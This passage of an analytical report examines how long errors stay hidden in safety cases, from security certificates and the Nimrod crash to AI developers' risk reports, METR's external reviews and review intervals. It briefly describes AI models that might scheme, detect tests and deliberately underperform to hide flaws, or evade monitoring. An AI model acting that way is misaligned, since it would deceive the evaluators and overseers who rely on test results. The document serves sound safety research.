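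A certificate can also end early if someone finds that the module does not comply, or if NIST withdraws approval for an algorithm. Sometimes a whole standard expires. NIST set 21 September 2026 as the last day agencies could use modules validated under the previous version, FIPS 140-2, in new systems. That date applied even to certificates that were only two or three years old.

A validation covers a specific version of a module, so a vendor that fixes a fault may have to wait for approval of the new version while the faulty one still has its certificate. According to NIST, some minor updates do not extend the certificate's expiry date.

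Certificates under Common Criteria, an international standard for testing the security of products such as smart cards and network equipment, are also limited to five years. Since 2019, participating countries have archived certificates that reach this limit. The EU's scheme, which is based on the same standard, allows a longer period only with a national authority's approval. A certificate means that the product resisted the attacks its evaluators knew about at the time. The vendor can have an unchanged product retested against newer attacks, and a certificate can be suspended or withdrawn if the product has a serious vulnerability.

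Smart cards have a stricter rule. Evaluators testing a card built on a certified chip normally accept the chip's test results only if they are at most 18 months old. This limit reflects how quickly attacks on chips improve, but it is still a round number that experts chose.

### How the Nimrod safety case hid an error

A review interval limits how long errors can stay hidden only if the reviews find them. Suppose a company reviews its safety case every five years, and the case has contained an error from the start. If each review has an even chance of finding the error, finding it takes ten years on average. If the chance is one in ten, it takes 50 years.

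The loss of a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft shows how badly such a check can fail. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review*, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 report for the British government, concluded that fuel had most likely escaped and ignited on a pipe carrying very hot air next to a fuel tank.

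The danger built up in stages. The pipe, which carried hot air between the engines, dated from 1969, when the Nimrod entered service. In about 1979, engineers added a cooling system that used the same hot air, so the pipework was hot for much more of each flight. In about 1989, they made the air-to-air refuelling equipment permanent, which increased the risk that fuel would overflow. At the time of the crash, the oldest design fault was 37 years old and the full combination about 17. Each change also made earlier judgements about the pipe out of date, so the accident involved both latent error and obsolescence.

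The manufacturer, BAE Systems, prepared a safety case for the Nimrod between 2002 and 2005. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that a competent one would have prevented the loss of XV230. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, but gave the Ministry of Defence the impression that the work was complete. The ministry's own team and QinetiQ, the company hired as an independent adviser, both failed to check the safety case properly, and QinetiQ still supported signing it off.

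Haddon-Cave thought the main reason was that nearly everyone assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. Those years were weaker evidence than they seemed, because Nimrods could not refuel in the air for more than a decade of that time, and a rare combination of leaking fuel and a hot pipe could easily stay hidden for the rest. A hot-air pipe had also burst on another Nimrod in November 2004, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been treated as a warning.

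The finished safety case then made the error harder to find. Anyone who worried about a fire near the pipe could now find a document in which experts had apparently considered the hazard. The document made people more confident, although much of it rested on the same 30 years of flying that had already made them confident. Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" to keep attention on what could go wrong.

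### Rules for AI developers

Review intervals for AI are much shorter. Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter asks each developer for a framework that describes how it manages severe risks and a report on each model that explains why the model's risks are acceptable. Developers should assess the framework at least every 12 months and update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions, such as when a model and its use have not changed or a more capable model will replace it within a month.

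An earlier update is due if the company has reason to think its justification no longer holds. The Code's examples include new tools for the model, more computing power for its answers, serious incidents or near misses, better test methods, and any other sign that the original assessment was materially inaccurate. The Code therefore covers hidden errors as well as obsolescence, but someone has to notice a sign of the error first. The six-month update may not reveal the error, because an unchanged model may be exempt.

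California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to review their safety frameworks at least once a year and to publish any material change within 30 days. They must publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. They must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, also requires a yearly review of the framework and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

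Among the companies, Anthropic has the clearest schedule. It publishes a risk report covering its models every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). If it releases a significantly more capable model in between, it explains how that model affects the analysis. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) links testing to events such as the release of a new frontier model or a significant change in how people can use one. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) calls for a new assessment when a later version of a model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.

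| Rule | Longest interval | What can force an earlier review |
|---|---|---|
| UK offshore safety cases | 5 years | Order from HSE; changes require a revision |
| UK nuclear safety cases | 10 years | Order from ONR |
| FIPS 140 certificates | 5 years, or 2 if interim | Non-compliance; withdrawal of an algorithm or standard |
| Common Criteria certificates | Usually 5 years | Serious vulnerability; major change to the product |
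| EU Code, framework | 12 months | Reason to doubt that it is adequate or that the company follows it |
| EU Code, reports on top models | 6 months, with exceptions | Changed model or use; incident; sign of an inaccurate assessment |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act, frameworks | 12 months | No general trigger |
| SB 53, summaries on internal use | 3 months, or another reasonable schedule | No general trigger |
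| Anthropic, risk reports | 6 months | Release of a significantly more capable model |
| OpenAI, model tests | None fixed | New frontier model; significant change in use |
| Google DeepMind, model assessments | None fixed | New capabilities; materially better performance |

The intervals for retesting AI models aren't based on data about hidden errors either. Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, called for new tests at least every three months. In October 2024 the company lengthened this to six months, partly to avoid rushed work. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, set the goal of testing models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of further training. These intervals are based on how fast models improve, which makes sense for replacing outdated results. But an error in a test can stay hidden however many times the company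 repeats that test.

Reviews tied to calendar dates or releases can also miss what happens inside a company. Anthropic's August 2026 report covered Model 2, an unreleased model that its staff already used heavily. In its June progress report, METR (2026) argued for assessing a whole company periodically instead of relying on one-off checks when it releases a model.

### An outside check on a claim of low risk

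In its August report, Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour by its models was low as of 15 July 2026. It supported this with narrower claims, including that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several other kinds of misalignment.

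The outside criticism came in October, in METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

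Their reason affects how long the conclusion will last. An argument based on limited ability weakens with each more capable model, even if it was entirely correct in July. Evidence that a model is well aligned, or that safeguards would stop it, could in principle carry over better to the next model, but the reviewers found this evidence weaker.

They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. How much a report of low risk should reassure people depends on how likely the company would have been to report a high risk if there were one. For example, suppose there is a 20% chance that the risk is high, and that a company reports low risk in 90% of cases where the risk is low. If it also reports low risk in 70% of cases where the risk is high, a report of low risk reduces the 20% chance only to 16%. If it reports low risk in just 10% of those cases, the chance falls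 to 3%.

Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed Anthropic's internal version of the report. It included examples, missing from the public version, that made them think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader of the public version could not have discovered this, however carefully they checked its argument. The reviewers worked only from the internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight, so they could not test whether the report left out other problems.

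Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. METR made minor changes, mostly in wording, in response to Anthropic's comments, but changed none of its conclusions. Anthropic has announced broader access for independent evaluators, and METR expects different terms for future reviews. These changes may address the problem of access, but not the criticism that the report's evidence was inadequate.

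### Months between claim and criticism

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk claims in 2026. Anthropic published the August report on 14 August, but the table's delays for that report run from 15 July, the date to which its claims apply.

| Anthropic's claim | Date of claim | METR's review | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 February | 12 March | 29 days |
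| Risk from automated research, February report | February | 8 May | 2 to 3 months |
| Risk from misalignment, August report | 15 July | 20 October | 97 days |
| Risk from automated research, August report | 15 July | 5 November | 113 days |

The first review was the quickest, but Anthropic had already sent a revised report by 3 March, nine days before METR (2026) published its assessment of the original. By the October review, Anthropic had described a new model, Claude Mythos 5.1, which the July claim did not cover. Each delay also fits within the three to six months between risk reports, so outside criticism can arrive just as the company is preparing the next one.

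The May review found a small latent error in Anthropic's summary of a survey about how its staff used its models. The summary counted a missing answer to one question as a "no". More seriously, METR (2026) thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, and said that from the report alone it would probably have rejected the conclusion of "very low" risk. It agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field.

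The November review concerned a threshold that Anthropic uses as an early warning, the point at which AI doubles the pace of progress compared with the rate before AI began to speed up research. In August SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic believed its models had not reached this threshold but was less confident of this than before. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk in July was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. If they had, the warning reached the public at least 113 days late.

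METR saw extensive private data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It reports that Anthropic let it publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence it had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep confidential information from speeding up other AI developers. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave METR as one of very few outsiders who can look for errors in the argument, and nobody else can fully check METR's reading of the evidence.

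## Do these base rates carry over to AI safety cases?

AI safety cases are too new and too few for anyone to have measured how long their errors stay hidden. Any estimate has to be based on figures for older artifacts, such as proofs and processors, and the right figure depends on what the safety case argues.

### Four kinds of argument

In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues sorted the possible arguments for an AI system's safety into inability, control, trustworthiness and deference. They expected developers to move through these categories in that order as models improve.

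An *inability* argument holds that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. Testers list the ways the model could cause one and design harmless *proxy tasks* that it would have to master first. They then show that it fails these tasks even after training on human demonstrations. For example, a model that can't find weaknesses in a login system, even when given the relevant information, presumably can't break into a company's servers. The argument also assumes that the training would have brought out any hidden ability, and that the testers thought of every plan that an attacker or the model might try.

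An inability argument resembles the security certificate of a smart card that withstood every attack its evaluators knew. The argument's test scores are evaluation results, and faults in evaluation results took a median of about eight months to surface. Its list of dangerous plans is more like a specification, and a gap in a specification can stay hidden much longer, as Spectre did.

A *control* argument holds that safeguards would stop a model that could cause a catastrophe from causing one. It resembles the claim that an encryption system will withstand attackers. A *trustworthiness* argument holds that the model could cause a catastrophe but won't, because it reliably behaves as intended. It most resembles the claim that a program almost never fails. Clymer and colleagues worry about rare inputs that testers never try, like the divisions the Pentium got wrong. A *deference* argument relies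 on the judgment of an AI adviser that has earned trust. The adviser has the same role as a proof assistant, so a fault in it could undermine every case it approved.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) keeps these four kinds and expects early cases to rely on inability, since the other three lack established methods. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan criticise this approach for concentrating on whether a finished model is safe to deploy. In aviation or nuclear power, a safety case covers a system from its first design to its retirement. An aircraft engine is safe because its designers made careful decisions throughout, and tests only add to the evidence from those decisions. If Feakins and colleagues are right, an AI safety case has little other evidence to rely on when its tests are wrong.

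### Is a safety case like a proof?

Like most published proofs, a safety case is a long argument in ordinary language that few people read closely. Its length matters because one bad step can be enough to break it. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined a small part of a case about cyberattacks. That part had seven components, all necessary, so 95% confidence in it required 99.3% confidence in each component. At the same confidence per component, a case with 50 necessary components would reach only 70%.

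*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes what one close reading found. Google DeepMind had argued in 2025 that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by *scheming*, or secretly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. DeepMind reasoned that a scheming model would need to understand its own situation and avoid notice as well as the most skilled humans. Its tests suggested that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities.

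Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on this case for three months. They found that DeepMind had not defined severe harm or made clear whether the claim covered only the model or also its tools. DeepMind had supported the premise about avoiding notice mainly with a short analogy to human employees, who supposedly can't cause severe harm under ordinary oversight. The reviewers gave two accidents as counterexamples. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a bad software change cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Only the CrowdStrike losses exceed the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but one counterexample is enough to refute such a general premise.

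There is also reason to expect safety cases to do better than proofs, because a safety case needs only an approximate conclusion, whereas a single exception makes a theorem false. Clymer and colleagues advise developers to show a *margin of safety* by also testing the model on easier versions of the dangerous tasks. If a developer would start to worry at a score of 50% and the model scores 5%, a ten-point scoring error doesn't change the conclusion. The margin has to be large, though, since the fault in KernelBench alone accounted for 31 points.

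A safety case can also rest on several independent arguments. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives an example from the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared might create a black hole. Physicists argued that any such black hole would evaporate at once. If it did not, it would probably keep an electric charge, and the Earth would already have survived similar black holes made by cosmic rays. If it were both stable and neutral, the long lives of certain dense stars showed that it would grow too slowly to matter. All three arguments would have to fail before anyone was in danger.

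Several lines of evidence add much less confidence if they can all fail for the same reason, as reviewers with the same blind spots can. In an AI safety case, the shared weakness could easily be the tests. A model that recognises tests and deliberately underperforms on them could make both an inability argument and a trustworthiness argument look sound when neither is.

Finally, developers can watch an AI system in use, and small failures may give warning before a large one. This helps only if someone looks at the records. Evidence of Anthropic's break-in incidents sat in its transcripts for months.

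### Why the older rates may be too kind

A capable model may be able to detect when it is being tested and change its behavior in ways that hide a flaw, which the Pentium could not do when Intel's engineers tested its division. The better a model is at this, the lower the rate at which flaws are discovered, and we can't estimate the size of this effect from older artifacts.

Secrecy also limits how many people can check the evidence. According to METR, much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted from the October assessment had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides were quite unsure about it. Almost no one else saw this evidence, even though ambiguous evidence benefits most from additional readers.

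A developer writing a safety case also wants to conclude that its system is safe. Mathematicians often hope that a theorem is true, but a developer may lose months of sales if the system is not found safe. Ord and colleagues point out that the wish for a particular result has misled many great scientists. The years that errors last in proofs and cryptographic code therefore seem a better guide to the reasoning in a safety case than the months that they last in popular benchmarks.

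### When the argument may be wrong

A developer might conclude that its model has a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe. Ord and colleagues observe that such a figure is only the chance of a catastrophe *if the argument is sound*. Write *X* for the catastrophe and *A* for the argument being sound. The real chance is

*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*) *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | not *A*) *P*(not *A*),

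where *P*(*X* | *A*) is the chance of *X* given that *A* is true. The developer's figure is *P*(*X* | *A*). If the argument has a 1% chance of failing, the first product is 0.99 in a million. The second depends on how dangerous the model would be if the argument failed.

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument fails | Overall chance | Compared with the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 in a million | 2 times |
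| 1 in 1,000 | 11 in a million | 11 times |
| 1 in 100 | 101 in a million | about 100 times |
| 1 in 10 | 1,001 in a million | about 1,000 times |

In all but the first row, nearly all the risk comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. More evidence of the same kind would hardly help, because cutting the claimed risk from one in a million to one in a billion would lower the third row only from 101 to 100. In the last row the overall chance is about 0.1%, which Clymer and colleagues use as an example of an acceptable limit. A 1% doubt about the argument would be enough to reach that limit.

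Is 1% a fair figure? Cokol, Iossifov and colleagues estimated in 2007 that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues cite this estimate and regard retraction rates as a lower limit on the rate of serious flaws. Bergman found wrong results in 13% of the mathematics papers he reviewed. But many flaws don't overturn a paper's conclusion, and only those that do should count towards *P*(not *A*).

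Another particle accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York, shows the difference. A 1999 analysis put the chance that it would destroy the Earth by creating an exotic form of matter at less than two in a billion per year. The collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the reasoning. The Earth's survival could not show that such disasters are rare, because nobody would be alive to observe one that destroyed it. Their corrected limit was even lower, below one in a trillion, so the conclusion held even though the original argument was flawed.

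One objection is that the formula would rule out every action, since nobody can be quite certain that even dropping a pencil is harmless. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a pencil to destroy the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as risky. The formula alone can't show that a model is dangerous, because *P*(*X* | not *A*) has to be estimated separately. For a weak chatbot that value is tiny, whatever mistakes its safety case contains. It grows as models become more capable, so the same 1% doubt about a safety case matters more with each generation.

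### Two clocks

METR measures that growth with a *time horizon*, the length of task that a model can complete half the time. Length means the time a human expert would need, and the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year (2<sup>12/3.6</sup> ≈ 10).

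A safety case might depend on a company's models being unable to complete projects that take an expert 100 hours. If the best model can complete 25-hour projects, the margin is two doublings, and a model released seven months later may use it up. A tenfold margin would last about a year. The old model's abilities stay much the same unless someone retrains it or gives it better tools, but developers also rely on its test results when judging new models. According to its reviewers, DeepMind assumes that if a model stays below an alert threshold, models developed before the next regular test will not reach the dangerous level either.

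These dates are rough. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, changed the analysis in several ways, and the doubling time always moved by less than 10%. Errors in the human completion times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way, which corresponds to about four months. The horizon of a single model is even less certain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the current pace, the ends of that interval are 13 months apart. METR also corrected a statistical mistake in its measurements in March 2026, so the data used to estimate obsolescence have contained latent errors too.

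Doublings of the time horizon also don't all represent the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that extrapolated horizons are 33 to 41 times as long as those OpenAI and Google observe in their own work, and that OpenAI's observed horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. Claims about messy research work may therefore stay true for longer than claims about tidy software tasks. But even if the relevant horizon doubled at a third of METR's pace, a fourfold margin would last less than two years, while faults in OpenSSL typically lasted four to seven years.

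### What an expiry date can catch

A six-month expiry date deals fairly well with obsolescence, because the developer has to look at the current system again. The table shows how many errors would still be hidden after six months, assuming a constant discovery rate.

| Mean hiding time | Borrowed from | Still hidden after 6 months | Still hidden after 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Published AI tests | 61% | 14% |
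| 2 years | New code in Linux or OpenSSL | 78% | 37% |
| 7 years | OpenSSL before 2021 | 93% | 75% |

In every row, most errors are still undetected when the safety case expires. The developer then writes a new case, and if it copies the faulty part, the error carries over into the next six months. The last column shows the figures after four such renewals.

Developers remove some errors by accident when they redo part of a safety case. If they build new tests, the faults in the old ones stop mattering, although the new tests have faults of their own, as OpenAI found when it replaced SWE-bench Verified. Errors last longest in the parts that nobody redoes, such as the list of dangers or the premise about what a scheming model would need.

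### Updating the case as the system changes

A *dynamic safety case* is one that the developer keeps up to date as the system changes. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes one in which each claim applies to a stated version of the system. The developer links claims to measurements, such as test scores or incident trends, and sets thresholds that trigger an alert. For autonomous machines, *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) proposes a similar process that combines formal verification during design with monitoring during operation.

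This is a good remedy for obsolescence. It can also expose a latent error if a monitor happens to check the false assumption, but it can just as easily preserve one. For example, one recommended argument is that a new version is as safe as the previous one. If a faulty test made the old version look safe, the same test will probably make the new one look equally safe.

Event triggers have a similar strength and weakness. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) says a case might be revised if someone discovers a clever way round the safeguards, and Clymer and colleagues want auditors to revoke approval at once if new evidence invalidates it. A trigger can prompt action sooner than a scheduled review, but someone has to agree that the event has happened. In late 2026 Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated AI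 progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report that the company had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in that assessment. As a partial solution, DeepMind's reviewers suggest that the safety case state in advance what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

### Finding errors that were there from the start

Ord and colleagues consider independent replication the most effective way to remove errors from a risk assessment. For a safety case, a second team could write its own argument from the system and the claim before reading the developer's. If each replication had a 50% chance of exposing an error, four of them would cut the 75% in the table's last row to about 5%. The reduction would be smaller if the teams overlooked the same things.

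Rebuilding a safety case is slow. The DeepMind review took about four person-months just to criticise an existing case, and METR's time horizon grows by nearly 80% in three months. But premises change less between models than test scores do, so a flaw found in a premise is still worth knowing about after a newer model arrives.

Clymer and colleagues suggest a trial-like process in which outside experts present a "risk case" against the developer's safety case and a regulator weighs both. Feakins and colleagues object that the UK Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, not to accompany them. This is a fair point about precedent, but it does not show that an opposing team would find fewer errors.

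Developers could also give outsiders a financial reason to look for flaws by paying them for each one confirmed. Barrett and colleagues already recommend outside "safety-case red-teamers", and AI makes a first search for flaws cheap. The best model in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) cost about four cents for each error it caught. But it made 512 comments on ten papers, which identified 71 errors from a list of 100. Litvak did not check whether the other comments were correct, and a developer would have to pay people to do that.

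Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers by altering or deleting passages, then gave the papers to eleven AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Running the same model three times found nothing new, but all the systems together caught 93. Planting errors thus measures a reviewer's detection rate, which is usually unknown when a review finds no errors. If a safety case has a one in three chance of containing a serious error, a clean report from a reviewer who catches 71% of errors lowers that chance to 13%, compared with 26% for a reviewer who catches 30%.

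How many errors a reviewer finds depends heavily on the task it is given. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested systems that write ordinary reviews on 115 papers with one planted error each, and the best system mentioned only 27% of them. *FLAWS* (2025) cites earlier work in which models were poor at finding flaws when asked for a general review and did better when asked specifically for errors. The difference in task may explain part of the gap, although the models and the planted errors also differed.

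All seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's experiment were omissions. One paper, for instance, was missing its statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. Safety cases are especially vulnerable to omissions, because a danger that the authors never considered leaves no faulty sentence for a reviewer to find. A fair test of safety-case reviewers would therefore have to delete whole threats or assumptions as well as alter numbers, and no AI developer appears to have published such a test.
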